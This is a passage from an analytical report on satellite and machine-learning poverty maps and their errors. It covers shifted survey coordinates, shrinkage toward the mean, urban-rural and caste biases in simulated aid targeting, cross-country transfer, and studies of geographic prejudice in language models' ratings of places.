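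In July 2025 the Gates Foundation gave ICF an emergency grant of $39 million, which runs until June 2028, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million. The combined $43 million is 18% of the value of the cancelled contract. The money keeps the data public and pays to complete interrupted surveys in fewer than 15 priority countries. Other donors and host governments fund some surveys directly. PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the programme had released six new datasets in six months and had 15 surveys under way. But Madeleine Short Fabic of ICF warned at the time that funding was slowing.

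According to Abdel Ghany, at the end of August 2026 the programme was still looking for donors and had no clear governance structure. Methodological research and training for national statistics offices had stopped. The DHS Program describes its funding as interim and enough for only some of its services. A UN task force plans to report on long-term solutions in March 2027.

The damage will probably be uneven. Countries that never depended on American money carried on without interruption. Mark Mather of PRB expects that if the programme breaks up into separate national efforts, better-resourced countries will continue and others will drop out. The poorest countries also have the fewest alternatives. The surveys provided 16% of the data on child deaths used in the UN's 2024 population estimates overall, but 57% for the least developed countries.

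Map makers therefore have older survey data where they most need new data. A delay of a few years may do little harm in ordinary times. Aiken and colleagues matched images from 2019 to surveys from 2010 to 2019 and saw no clear relationship between the time gap and accuracy. That finding is less reassuring for a country where war or drought has displaced people since the last survey.

### Shifted coordinates

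Where surveys do take place, the programme shifts the published cluster locations to protect the people interviewed. The limit is 2 kilometres in towns and 5 in the countryside. If every distance up to the limit is equally likely, the average shift is 1 kilometre in towns and 2.5 in the countryside.

A model trained on these coordinates sometimes learns from the wrong image. A slum's low score may be paired with an image centred on the prosperous district next door, and that district's high score with an image of the slum. These mismatches weaken the relationship between images and wealth in the training data, which further shrinks the model's predictions toward the mean.

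Researchers compensate by using a wide area around each point, but this makes nearby neighbourhoods hard for the model to distinguish. Pettersson and colleagues use squares 6.72 kilometres on a side, or about 45 square kilometres, so two neighbourhoods 1 kilometre apart, one directly east of the other, share 85% of their image. In a city, one may be a slum and the other a wealthy suburb. Villages a similar distance apart are more likely to be about equally poor, so the smaller urban shift may well do more harm than the larger rural one.

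The shift also affects the test, because the coordinates of the clusters that researchers hold back to check the model are shifted too. Some of the apparent error therefore comes from the coordinates, and R² may understate the map's accuracy. Outside researchers can't easily separate the two effects without the true locations.

### Testing maps against a known truth

To avoid these problems, researchers need to test a map where everyone's true poverty status is known. Corral, Henderson and Segovia (2025), in *Poverty mapping in the age of machine learning*, came close to this with Mexico's 2015 Intercensal Survey, which covered 2.8 million households. They treated those households as the entire population of an imaginary country, which gave them an exact poverty rate for each municipality. They then drew 500 samples from this population, each standing in for an ordinary survey, and used them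 to make poverty maps by several methods.

The economists used gradient boosting, a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The World Bank's *Can machine learning help us create a better poverty map?*, a summary by the same economists, lists the three sets of municipal data they gave the model: census averages, publicly available geographic data, and a mixture of both. For comparison, they made traditional maps, including some that used a formula fitted to the survey to simulate the welfare of every household in the census.

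Machine learning rivalled the traditional maps when it used census averages, but it did poorly against the true poverty rates when it used only public geographic data, the closest of the three versions to existing machine-learning maps. It also chose recipients no better than traditional methods in simulated aid programmes, according to the 2023 working paper. The test covers one middle-income country and uses ready-made geographic variables, so a neural network trained on the images themselves might do better. The results suggest that data quality matters at least as much as the algorithm, which is a concern for a technology whose main appeal is that it works where good data are missing.

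The economists also showed that the usual check can rank a worse map above a better one. Researchers normally compare predictions with survey estimates for small areas, which are noisy because each depends on few interviews. Suppose true poverty rates have a variance of 100 across municipalities and sampling error adds another 50. Even a perfect map would then have an R² of only 1 − 50 ÷ 150, or 0.67. If the noise is greater in remote areas, where interviewers reach fewer households, a map will look less accurate there even when it isn't. If researchers test a model on the data they trained it on, it can also score higher by reproducing the survey's errors.

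Their other complaint is that R² and correlation ignore systematic over- or underestimation. This is true of correlation, and of R² calculated as a squared correlation, but the squared-error formula given earlier does penalise such bias. The distinction matters more for counting the poor than for ranking places within a country.

Other economists have reached more favourable conclusions with similar methods. *Small Area Estimation of Monetary Poverty in Mexico*, by Newhouse, Merfeld and colleagues, found that adding satellite images to a household survey made poverty estimates for Mexican municipalities more precise and accurate. Merfeld and Newhouse (2023) drew samples from censuses in four countries and combined them with public geographic data. All three of their machine-learning methods outperformed a traditional linear model. These results conflict less with the Mexican test than they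 seem to, because the comparisons differ. Geographic data can improve estimates from a sparse survey, and machine learning can use those data better than a linear model does, but the resulting map can still be worse than one made with a census.

*How accurate is a poverty map based on remote sensing data?* (van der Weide, Blankespoor and colleagues, 2024) compares two poverty maps of Malawi, one made with census data and the other with satellite-derived data instead. The maps showed the same broad geography of poverty but differed markedly in some places. The satellite-based map may be good enough for a national overview, but where the two differ, the choice of map could decide whether anyone in a village receives aid.

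Watmough, Brockington and colleagues (2025) argue in *A perspective on the interpretability of poverty maps derived from Earth Observation* that models trained on raw images often look highly accurate but prove flawed when someone examines a particular local context. They prefer maps built from features that residents and officials can check, such as road access, building materials and crop health. This is a perspective article, so it is weaker evidence than the Mexican experiment of how often maps fail. Watmough also concedes, in the University of Edinburgh's *Using Earth Observation and Machine Learning for poverty mapping*, that the field needs more and better training data, which he calls prohibitively expensive.

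Some map makers, including Pettersson and colleagues, partly address these critics' concerns by publishing prediction intervals. But the intervals are meant to contain the asset score a survey would find, so they would be no wider for a neighbourhood of tenants who own televisions but have too little to eat.

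## Satellite maps: errors between town and country, and between castes

A satellite model adds its own errors to those of the survey it learns from, and these errors differ between kinds of places. Researchers have mostly compared urban areas with rural ones, and one large study compared castes. The differences they found arise largely because the models make predictions that are too close to the average and treat buildings and roads as signs of wealth.

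### Why poor places look richer on the map

Villages that look alike from above can differ a good deal in wealth. Suppose the training data include a hundred villages with similar roofs, roads and fields, some destitute and others slightly better off than the country as a whole. A model can't tell them apart from the images, so the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average wealth, which is too high for the destitute villages and too low for the better-off ones.

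The pull is stronger where training examples are scarce. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* gives the example of an image that suggests an asset score of 80. If the training data contain only one score of 80 but thousands of scores around 70, the model will pull its prediction towards 70.

The size of the effect follows from R². Measure wealth as the distance from the national average, and write y for a place's true wealth, ŷ for the prediction and e for the error, so that y = ŷ + e. A model is well calibrated if the places with a given prediction really do have that wealth on average. The error is then unrelated to the prediction, and the variances add up:

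Var(y) = Var(ŷ) + Var(e)

R² = 1 − Var(e) ÷ Var(y) = Var(ŷ) ÷ Var(y)

Now plot predictions against true wealth and fit a straight line. Its slope is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of true wealth. Because ŷ is unrelated to e, its covariance with y is simply Var(ŷ), so

slope = Cov(ŷ, y) ÷ Var(y) = Var(ŷ) ÷ Var(y) = R²

On average, the prediction therefore changes by only R² units for each unit of true wealth. If a village is two standard deviations below the national average, a model with an R² of 0.5 will typically place it one below, and a model with an R² of 0.75 will place it one and a half below.

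Real maps come close to this. The same paper trained models on survey clusters from 30 African countries and measured an average slope of 0.79, with R² between 0.74 and 0.76. On the 100-point asset index, a village 30 points below the average would appear about 24 points below it. The paper also tried a training rule devised by Nathan Ratledge and colleagues, which penalises the largest average error in any fifth of the wealth distribution. The slope rose to 0.99, which almost eliminated the shrinkage, so the poorest villages no longer appeared too rich on average. But R² fell to between 0.67 and 0.70, as the typical prediction was further from the survey score.

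Some of the measured shrinkage comes from noise in the survey. In the earlier example, where survey noise limited a perfect map's R² to 0.67, the slope would also be 0.67. Some of the places with the lowest survey scores are there because interviewers happened to meet unusually poor households, and a good map should put those places closer to the average.

Shrinkage toward the mean distorts any count of the poor, but it affects a list of aid recipients less directly. If every village's predicted distance from the mean were exactly 0.79 times its true distance, the villages would still be ranked correctly and the right ones would receive aid. Places lose aid because real predictions vary around that ratio, which changes the ranking. Whether rural or urban places lose more depends on what the model can recognise in the images.

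### Buildings and roads as a sign of wealth

Since cities are usually richer than the countryside, a model can predict wealth fairly well across a country just by telling the two apart. Computer scientists call this a shortcut, and some models that read X-rays rely on shortcuts too. This one hides the urban poor, because slums also have dense buildings and nearby roads. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) write in *Learning Multidimensional Urban Poverty Representation with Satellite Imagery* that models relying solely on signs of urbanisation often correlate weakly with poverty, since unplanned growth can obscure the differences within a city. They instead look for several signs of deprivation, including poor accessibility, in very detailed images.

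The shortcut and ordinary random error shift aid in opposite directions, as a hypothetical country illustrates. In this country, 60% of places are rural. Average wealth is 0.5 units below the national mean in rural places and 0.75 units above it in cities. Within each group, wealth is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.8, which makes the national standard deviation about 1. Rural places make up 96% of the poorest fifth.

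Two maps of this country have the same average squared error, about half of the total variance, but different kinds of error:

- The random map gives each place its true wealth plus a random error. The fifth of places that it ranks poorest is 91% rural. Random errors push some urban places below the cutoff, and there are few poor urban places for them to push the other way. Shrinking all the estimates by the same factor would improve their calibration but leave the list unchanged.
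- The shortcut map identifies every urban place correctly but contains little information about differences within the cities or within the countryside. Its poorest fifth is almost 100% rural. It pulls each poor neighbourhood towards the urban average, which is far above the cutoff.

The two maps are equally accurate by the usual measure, but the countryside loses 5 percentage points of the aid under the random map and gains 4 under the shortcut map. In the random map, calibrated predictions shrink toward the national mean, which makes the poor countryside look richer than it is. In the shortcut map, they shrink toward the mean of each place's own group, so the map misses poor people in the richer group.

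### Accuracy within cities and within the countryside

Aiken and colleagues looked for both patterns in ten countries, training a separate model for each and averaging the results over 100 random splits of the data. Their image filters were random and fixed in advance, so they were not tuned to detect wealth or cities. They ranked survey clusters in seven countries, municipalities in Mexico, groups of villages and towns in India, and much larger census areas in the United States.

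The maps ranked places much better across a whole country than within its cities or its countryside. Rank correlation was between 0.71 and 0.83 nationally, between 0.51 and 0.74 among urban places, and between 0.40 and 0.82 among rural ones. In every country, the correlation for urban places, rural places or both was more than 0.09 below the national figure. Urban places were easier to rank than rural ones in Colombia, Peru and the United States, and harder in the other seven countries.

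Part of this drop would occur even with a good model, because wealth varies less within a group than across a country. But the researchers found other signs of a shortcut. They trained a second set of models to predict only whether a place was urban, and checked how well those predictions ranked places by wealth. In Honduras the rank correlation was 0.75, against 0.82 for the model trained on wealth. In Indonesia the figures were 0.71 and 0.78. Outside India and the United States, the two kinds of model never differed by more than 0.26.

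The official urban or rural label gives another way to judge how much the images add. The squared correlation between wealth and this label is the R² of a model that predicts wealth from the label alone. The table compares this with the satellite map's R², then shows how simulated aid for the poorest 20% of places would be divided.

| Country | R² of the map | R² of the urban label alone | Rural share of aid, chosen by survey | Rural share of aid, chosen by map | Change in points |
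|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | 0.69 | 0.59 | 97.4% | 92.4% | −4.9 |
| Colombia | 0.70 | 0.59 | 88.9% | 84.7% | −4.2 |
| Honduras | 0.66 | 0.58 | 99.7% | 96.3% | −3.5 |
| Kenya | 0.58 | 0.35 | 90.9% | 87.6% | −3.3 |
| Nigeria | 0.65 | 0.32 | 93.1% | 90.7% | −2.4 |
| Mexico | 0.66 | 0.26 | 90.2% | 88.5% | −1.7 |
| Indonesia | 0.58 | 0.52 | 97.8% | 96.5% | −1.3 |
| India | 0.52 | 0.12 | 100.0% | 99.3% | −0.7 |
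| United States | 0.49 | 0.08 | 50.0% | 52.1% | +2.1 |
| Philippines | 0.47 | 0.28 | 90.3% | 93.6% | +3.3 |

The map's R² is 0.40 higher than that of the urban-rural label in Mexico, but only 0.06 higher in Indonesia. A published R² of around 0.6 can therefore come from a model that distinguishes rich villages from poor ones or from one that mainly identifies cities.

The difference matters for programmes that operate only in cities or only in the countryside, as many do. When the researchers used their maps to select the poorest fifth of places in a whole country, they found between 54% and 71% of the places that were actually that poor, compared with the 20% that random selection would find. The range was 46% to 65% among urban places alone and 38% to 73% among rural places alone.

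### Who gains and loses aid

Rural areas received less aid than they should have in eight of the ten countries, by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points. They received 2 to 3 points too much in the Philippines and the United States. Aiken and colleagues mainly attribute the rural losses to shrinkage toward the mean and the two rural gains to reliance on signs of urbanisation.

They support this with a noise baseline, which works like the random map in the invented country. They added random errors to the survey scores, with the same average squared error as the satellite predictions, and ran the aid programme again. In most countries the noise made rural places rank as richer than they were, usually by more than the satellite map did, so rural areas would have fared worse under random error of that size. The urban shortcut in the satellite models probably offsets some of this damage by making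 cities look rich. In the Philippines and the United States, the noise and the satellite map pushed the ranking in opposite directions, so random error can't explain the results there.

If the two errors partly cancel in the other countries, reducing only one could make the division of aid worse. For example, a model that got better at finding slums but still overestimated rural wealth might shift more aid away from poor villages. The study also recalibrated the maps separately for urban and rural areas, with mixed results.

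The evidence for the explanation is weaker in individual countries. It fits well in the Philippines, where about 10% of the poorest places are urban and a model that associates cities with wealth would miss them. But Aiken and colleagues also suggest that rural areas gain where the link between urbanisation and wealth is weak. The link is slightly weaker in Mexico than in the Philippines, yet rural Mexico lost aid. Rural areas also lost aid in India, where the link is weaker still, but India is a poor test because virtually all of its poorest places are rural and a map can hardly select more rural places.

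The United States is the most puzzling case. The urban label alone has an R² of 0.08, and predictions of whether a place is urban have a rank correlation of only 0.24 with wealth, so American models must rely on other information for most of their accuracy. Yet across the 100 splits, rural areas gained more aid when the wealth predictions were more closely tied to the urban predictions, with a correlation of 0.47, which supports the shortcut explanation. In the other nine countries the same correlation was between −0.11 and 0.19. The corresponding correlation for shrinkage had the expected sign in all ten countries, but the strongest was −0.31, in Kenya. A strong correlation is hard to detect in these tests because different random splits of one country's data produce similar models. Even so, the results leave most of the variation in aid unexplained.

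The size of a loss also depends on how much aid the group should have received. Peru's change of 4.9 points is the largest in the table, but rural Peru loses only about a twentieth of its aid, because nearly all of the aid should go there. The 3.3-point change in the Philippines cuts the urban share from 9.7% to 6.4%, a loss of a third. Even if every urban place on the Philippine map's list were among the poorest, the programme would miss at least a third of the urban places that qualified.

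Between 29% and 46% of the places on each national list did not belong there, but the net transfer between town and country was never more than 5%. Many of the errors therefore moved aid from one village to another, or from one urban neighbourhood to another. An audit that compared only urban and rural totals would miss these errors.

Average rank errors can mislead here too, because they include places far from the cutoff. In Nigeria, the map on average ranked rural places as slightly poorer than they were, which should have helped them, but they still lost 2.4 points of aid.

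The study counts each place equally, whatever its population, and uses each country's own definition of urban, so comparisons between countries are rough. In Mexico, a municipality is rural if most of its people live in communities of fewer than 2,500, while the American definition of rural allows a largest town of up to 20,000. The study, from 2023, also uses simple image features. Later neural networks are more accurate overall, but they may not be better at distinguishing rich from poor within cities, since a higher national R² can also come from recognising cities more reliably.

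Urban-rural gaps also occur in tasks that don't involve wealth. Zhang and Chunara (2024), in *Mitigating Urban-Rural Disparities in Contrastive Representation Learning with Satellite Imagery*, studied models that label the land cover in an image. A road can look different in a city and in the countryside, so a model may recognise it better in one than in the other. Zhang and Chunara reduced the gap by removing misleading visual features that were unevenly spread between the two settings. People can check land-cover labels by looking at the image, so this gap can't come from a survey that measures the wrong kind of wealth.

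### East Africa

In *Spatial heterogeneity in machine learning-based poverty mapping*, Ru, Tennant and colleagues (2026) found that models for East Africa overestimated welfare in poor regions, rural areas and places whose economies depend on a single sector. The models tended to underestimate welfare in richer, more urban places with a mix of industries.

Some of the overestimation in poor regions would occur even if the model made the best possible use of its data, because any well-calibrated model with an R² below 1 will overestimate welfare in the poorest places on average. The rural result is more informative, because a model that can identify rural places and adjust its average for them should not overestimate rural welfare as a whole. If it does, either it has failed to capture the difference between rural and urban places, or the rural places in its test data differ from those in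 its training data.

Ru and colleagues also tested spatial models, which take location into account and can, for example, give a paved road more weight in one region than in another. Ordinary models apply the same rules everywhere. The spatial models were more accurate overall, but they improved only marginally on ordinary models in the places where those did badly, and they did not remove the biases in areas without surveys. One likely reason is that a model needs nearby survey clusters to learn local rules, and unsurveyed areas have none. The researchers recommend more representative training data and better satellite measures of rural and poor areas.

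As in East Africa, the models in the ten-country study overestimated rural wealth and underestimated urban wealth on average. Who would lose aid in East Africa depends on the direction of these errors, but also on how many poor people live in cities and how well the model can find them. In Kenya, the one country in the region that Aiken and colleagues covered, rural areas lost 3.3 points.

### Scheduled castes and tribes in India

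Caste and ethnicity are harder to audit on a satellite map, because the map estimates the wealth of places and most places contain several groups. India, unusually, has figures for the share of scheduled castes and scheduled tribes in nearly every village. Kondmann and Zhu used them in 2021 to check poverty predictions for 525,255 villages.

Two models, a linear regression and a random forest (which averages many decision trees), predicted each village's poverty rate from its average brightness at night and its coordinates. Both were trained on 20 of India's 36 states and territories and tested on the rest, so they could not simply copy the poverty rates of neighbouring villages. The predictions were weak, with an R² of 0.19 for the regression and 0.32 for the random forest, and only 0.11 to 0.12 without the coordinates. More than a quarter of the villages emitted no light that the satellite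 could detect.

The researchers then used the matching method described earlier to compare villages that had an above-median share of a group with similar villages below the median. The table gives the difference in average prediction error between the two sets of villages.

| Group | Poverty, regression | Poverty, random forest | Full electrification, regression | Full electrification, random forest |
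|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled tribes | +1.1 points | +1.2 points | −1.3 points | −0.9 points |
| Scheduled castes | −0.3 points | −0.4 points | +0.3 points | +0.1 points |

Relative to their matches, villages with scheduled tribes looked poorer and less electrified than they were, and villages with many members of scheduled castes looked richer and better electrified. Kondmann and Zhu suggest that governments may invest less in tribal villages, for example in street lighting, which would make them darker than equally poor neighbours. Scheduled castes are more evenly spread across the country, and light from wealthier places nearby may spill over into their villages. The researchers did not test either explanation and say they cannot tell discrimination in public spending from cultural or other differences.

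The differences between groups are small compared with the models' ordinary errors. Poverty rates had a standard deviation of 22 points, and at an R² of 0.32 the typical error is about 18 points, some fifteen times the largest group difference. Small biases can still affect a ranking because shrinkage makes the predictions vary less than actual poverty rates. If the random forest is well calibrated, its predictions have a standard deviation of only about 12 points. In a programme that selects the poorest fifth of villages, raising a group's predicted poverty rate by 1.2 points, a tenth of a standard deviation, would then increase its villages' chance of selection from 20% to about 23%. Lowering the predicted rate by 0.4 points would reduce that chance to about 19%.

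The error would therefore bring scheduled tribes more aid than equally poor villages receive. Kondmann and Zhu treat both results as a warning of bias, but in a cash programme only the smaller error, which affects scheduled castes, would deny people money. The tribal result could do harm in other uses. For example, a government that judged its anti-poverty work by the map might overlook real progress in tribal villages.

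The tribal result compares tribal villages only with their matches, and shrinkage pulls the estimates for both toward the average, so the map can still understate poverty in tribal villages. If a tribal village has a poverty rate of 45% and the average is 35%, a model with an R² of 0.32 would typically predict about 38% for villages that poor. The extra 1.2 points would raise the estimate for this village to a little over 39%, which is still more than 5 points too low.

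The study may not have measured the effect of caste or tribe precisely. More than half of all villages have no members of scheduled tribes, so a village with only a few can be above the median for tribal share. Grouping such villages with wholly tribal ones probably dilutes any effect. The matching also did not account for roads, markets or distance from a town. It did include electrification, but the measure was crude, because a village counted as electrified only if every household had power for all purposes.

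The ground truth is another weak point. Economists had estimated consumption in these villages with a formula based on household assets recorded in a census, rather than measuring it through interviews. If that formula is less accurate for tribal households, for instance because they own different things, the error would appear in this audit as bias in the satellite map.

The study describes all the differences as highly significant, but with 78,990 villages in the poverty comparison, almost any difference would be. Some of the reported test statistics are also hard to reconcile with the results. In the regression, the caste difference in poverty is less than a third as large as the tribal difference and comes from the same number of villages, yet its test statistic is 43, compared with 19 for the tribal difference. The results point in the same direction under two methods, which is better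 evidence than the significance tests, although both methods used the same lights and the same villages.

### Other groups

Few researchers have audited satellite maps by ethnicity, caste or religion since then. Recent work has looked at other divisions. For example, *Equitable AI* (Goodman, Nolan and colleagues, 2025) studies gender in models that predict asset wealth from satellite and other geographic data. The Indian results come from an old night-light sensor and very simple models, and may not hold for maps made from daytime images. The metal roofs and paved roads visible in those images could indicate wealth in a minority's villages better or worse than brightness at night does.

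Aiken and colleagues chose to compare urban and rural areas partly because race, religion and age are often related to where people live. Errors between urban and rural areas will therefore affect those groups too, though usually less strongly. In their Philippine simulation, 5.4% of urban places and 28.2% of rural ones should have received aid, but the map selected 3.5% and 29.3%. If a religious minority had four fifths of its communities in cities, and those communities were otherwise typical of their surroundings, 10.0% of them should receive aid but the map would select 8.7%. A minority spread across urban and rural areas in the same proportions as everyone else would not lose aid this way, but it still could if its homes or villages looked richer from above than others with the same wealth.

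## Using a model in countries it was not trained on

Each map in the ten-country study came from a model trained on data from the same country. Many countries have no recent survey, so an agency mapping them has to use a model trained elsewhere, which researchers call transfer. Gaebel (2025), in *Strategic Transferability in Poverty Map Inference*, cites figures showing that from 2000 to 2010, two thirds of African countries carried out fewer than two surveys suitable for estimating poverty and about a quarter carried out none.

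### Why models fail across borders

A model can fail in a new country because the images look unlike anything in its training data. For example, if the training countries have compact villages along roads, the training data includes few relevant examples for a country of scattered farmsteads.

A model can also fail when the images look familiar but the features in them relate to wealth differently. A metal roof may be a sign of comfort where most families use thatch, but it carries no information about wealth where a government housing scheme gave every family one. Large irrigated fields may belong to prosperous smallholders in one country and to a plantation with very poor workers in another.

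Surveys differ too. Statisticians recalculate the standard wealth index of the Demographic and Health Surveys for each survey, so a household's score shows its wealth relative to other households in the same country and year. The International Wealth Index, the 100-point scale that Pettersson and colleagues use, gives an asset the same weight everywhere, but owning a television may still correspond to different levels of consumption in different countries.

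*Transfer Learning for Socioeconomic Estimation in Forced-Displacement Settings* (Ndung'u, Daoud and colleagues, 2026) applied a model trained on surveys of about 1.2 million households in 36 African countries to refugee camps and nearby communities in South Sudan, Cameroon and Zambia. The predictions bunched around the training data's average. R² was near zero or negative, so guessing the local average would have worked about as well or better.

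Camps look different from ordinary villages, and many of their residents have lost their possessions and depend on aid. The researchers also measured wealth differently, using an index designed for displaced people, and one of their two surveys had no questions about assets. These differences were probably a bigger obstacle than national borders, since Cameroon and Zambia have both had national surveys of the kind the model learned from. When the researchers retrained part of the network on the new surveys, R² rose to 0.62 in South Sudan, 0.44 in Zambia and 0.28 in Cameroon.

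### Relative and absolute wealth

A relative wealth map compares each place with its country's average, while an absolute map puts places in different countries on one scale. Confusing the two can send aid to the wrong country. In an invented example, two countries each have 1,000 villages, with 200 in each fifth of the wealth distribution.

| Asset score | Poorest fifth | Second | Middle | Fourth | Richest fifth |
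|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, absolute | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Country A, relative | −20 | −10 | 0 | +10 | +20 |
| Country B, absolute | 4 | 12 | 20 | 28 | 36 |
| Country B, relative | −16 | −8 | 0 | +8 | +16 |

An agency has money to help 400 villages. The 400 poorest are all in Country B, with scores of 4 or 12. But if the agency ranks all the villages by relative score, Country A's poorest fifth comes first and Country B's poorest fifth second. Half the money then goes to Country A villages with a score of 30, while 200 villages with a score of 12 get nothing. Four fifths of Country B's villages are poorer than the Country A villages that receive aid.

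An absolute map can also rank villages correctly but score them all too high or too low. Suppose a model trained in Country A scores every village in Country B 15 points too high. A programme for the poorest fifth of Country B would still choose the right villages. But a donor that divided its budget between countries by the number of villages scoring below 25 would count 200 in Country B instead of 600.

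Models used in a new country seem to rank places better than they estimate the actual level for each place. Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026), in *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring*, tested a model called Tempov on African countries left out of its training. The squared correlation between predicted and surveyed wealth was above 0.65, close to the 0.68 they obtained with data from the same country. But squared correlation ignores errors in level, and they acknowledge that the level is harder to predict across borders. The displacement study found a similar gap even after retraining. In South Sudan, the squared correlation was 0.79, but R², which does count errors in level, was only 0.62.

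Chi and colleagues' 2022 wealth estimates are relative. *Global high-resolution estimates of the UN Human Development Index using satellite imagery* (Sherman, Proctor and colleagues, 2026) provides absolute estimates by combining satellite images with official statistics. The index covers income, education and life expectancy. The model predicts how far each province's index is from its country's average, and the researchers then add the known national average.

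For provinces in countries left out of training, this method explained 96% of the variation worldwide but only 52% of the variation within countries. These figures imply that about 8% of the total variation is within countries ((1 − 0.96) ÷ (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.08), so giving every province its national average, without using any images, would produce an R² of about 0.92.

Of the variation within countries in the parts of the index, the images explained 56% for income per head and 51% for adults' years of schooling, but only 5% for life expectancy. An agency that used the map to direct health aid would learn almost nothing from the images about where people die younger. The method also requires a reliable national average, which a country without surveys may not have.

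### How researchers test transfer

The simplest test holds back a random sample of survey clusters. It can overstate a model's accuracy because a test cluster may be only a few kilometres from a training cluster, with much of the same landscape in both images. A model that has in effect memorised the area will score well on this test.

Splitting the data by area avoids this. Pettersson and colleagues used square images with a diagonal of 9.5 kilometres, so they put clusters closer together than that in the same group and kept each group on one side of the split. Almost all of Burundi's clusters formed a single chain, as did many along the Nile. They cut these chains into smaller groups and dropped clusters near the cuts. Their R² of 0.75 comes from this stricter test, but the training data still included other areas of the same countries.

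In Sri Lanka, *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* compared two ways of dividing places into training and test sets: at random, or by keeping all the villages and neighbourhoods of a larger division together. The model found 83% of the poorest quarter of places under the split by division, and 4.1 percentage points more under the random split. The true difference may be larger, because nearby places on opposite sides of a division's border could still end up in different sets.

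The hardest of these tests leaves whole countries out of the training data. Gaebel reports that Yeh and colleagues' 2020 figure of up to 70% comes from such a test. In 2021, the PovertyMap benchmark, part of the WILDS collection, made this a standard test for machine-learning researchers.

Murugaboopathy, Jerzak and Daoud (2026), in *Platonic Representations for Poverty Mapping*, ran several tests on the same data from about 60,000 African survey clusters. They used satellite images, text about each place, or both. A language model wrote the text from the place's name, its coordinates and the year. The table shows R² for their best language model.

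| Input | Random split | Whole years left out | Whole countries left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Language model | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Both | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.53 |

For every input, leaving out countries reduced performance more than leaving out years. The satellite result of 0.45 is well below Yeh's 70%, partly because the two measures differ. Sherman and colleagues list Yeh's results as squared correlations.

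The fall in R² also somewhat overstates the loss of accuracy. The satellite model's typical error rose 15%, from 11.5 to 13.2 points on the 100-point scale. R² fell further because it measures error relative to the variation in wealth, and wealth varied less in the left-out countries.

Results depended heavily on which countries the researchers left out of training. For the combined model, 95% of the repeated tests gave an R² between 0.34 and 0.72, so the average of 0.53 is a poor guide to what an agency can expect in any one country.

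Gaebel took models trained in some African countries and applied them in others, covering six countries in total and using data on night lights, population density, mobile phone towers and mapped infrastructure. Adding training data from similar countries could improve the predictions, but adding data from dissimilar countries often made them worse. An agency may therefore do better with a model trained on data from a few comparable countries than with one trained on every available survey.

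### Which countries do worst

Nobody can calculate a model's error in the countries where transfer matters most, because checking predictions requires survey data. Researchers can test transfer only by leaving countries that have surveys out of the training data. Pettersson and colleagues, for example, have no data from Sudan, South Sudan, Somalia, Eritrea or Libya. If war and displacement change how wealth looks from above, as the results from refugee camps suggest, transfer to these countries will be less accurate than the published tests indicate.

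The limited evidence suggests that predictions are uncertain more because of a lack of surveys than because of poverty itself. On Pettersson and colleagues' map of Africa, the width of the prediction intervals has no clear relationship with wealth. Most of North Africa is relatively rich but has wide intervals. Egypt's intervals are not wide, and it supplied many of the training clusters, whereas Algeria, Tunisia and Libya supplied none. However, interval width is only the model's own estimate of its uncertainty, and the researchers have not established that the intervals are reliable across the whole map.

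In the displacement study, results were best for South Sudan, one of the world's poorest countries, and worst for Cameroon. Ndung'u and colleagues attribute this partly to South Sudan's larger sample. But poor countries often lack data. Sherman and colleagues note that only about half of the lowest-income countries have held a census in the past decade.

### Rival maps of the same country

Where no survey exists, an agency might compare two maps made by different methods. For Malawi, Sherman and colleagues cite a correlation above 0.9 between a map based on census data and one based on satellite and other geographic data. But the two maps of Malawi that van der Weide and colleagues compared differed markedly in some places.

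Both findings can be true. If wealth on each map follows a bell curve and the correlation between the maps is 0.9, their lists of the poorest fifth of places share only about 75% of their entries. About a quarter of the places on each list would then receive aid under one map but not the other.

*Estimating global economic well-being with unlit settlements* reports that its map of Nigeria, based on the share of settlements with no detectable light at night, agrees with a wealth map produced by deep learning. This agreement is limited evidence that either map is accurate, because two maps that rely on similar satellite data can have the same errors, such as overestimating wealth in well-lit slums.

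Maps at different scales disagree far more. Sherman and colleagues sorted people into fifths of their own country's distribution, first by their province's average and then by the estimate for their municipality. For 58% of the world's population, the two methods gave different fifths. Some of this disagreement is an artefact, because the provincial method puts everyone in a country without provincial data in the middle fifth, and the municipal estimates also contain errors.

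### Language models asked about places

A language model can estimate the wealth of a place from what people have written about it, without an image. In Murugaboopathy and colleagues' tests, this worked about as well as satellite images. Combining the two helped most in places such as South Africa and conflict-affected parts of central Africa. Text from an AI agent that searched the web about each place predicted wealth less well than the language model's own knowledge.

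Leaving out a country is a weaker test for a language model, because its training text probably included information about that country. Even so, the language model's R² fell from 0.67 to 0.44, nearly the same as the satellite model's. General knowledge of a country evidently does not replace local survey data.

Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, asked language models to rate 2,000 places worldwide from 0.0 to 9.9. The models ranked places well on measurable facts, with rank correlations of up to 0.85 for infant mortality and 0.82 for brightness at night. But they tended to rate residents of places with high infant mortality as less intelligent, moral and attractive. Their ratings of such traits had rank correlations with infant survival of up to 0.70.

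To compare models, the researchers devised a bias score:

B = ρ × D × a²

Here ρ is the rank correlation between the ratings and infant mortality, D is the average distance of the ratings from their mean, and a is the share of questions the model answers. A negative score means the model gives lower ratings to places with poorer living conditions. Google's Gemini Pro was considerably more biased than OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo.

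In *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues repeated the test that November with six newer models built to choose among fixed answers. Given place names and nearby landmarks, the best of them reached rank correlations of 0.93 for infant mortality and 0.88 for night lights, somewhat above the 2024 figures. All six models still rated residents of places with higher infant mortality lower on all five personal traits, and three were more biased about intelligence than Gemini Pro had been.

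OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored close to zero on intelligence, morality and attractiveness because it rated almost every place about 5.0. But the small differences in its intelligence ratings still correlated with infant mortality. If ρ is −0.7 and the ratings differ from their mean by 0.05 points on average, the score is only −0.035, but the order of places is as biased as it would be with large differences.

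A low wealth rating would help a poor place receive aid. The prejudice is more dangerous if an agency also uses a model to judge the people there, for example by assessing which villages would make good use of a grant.

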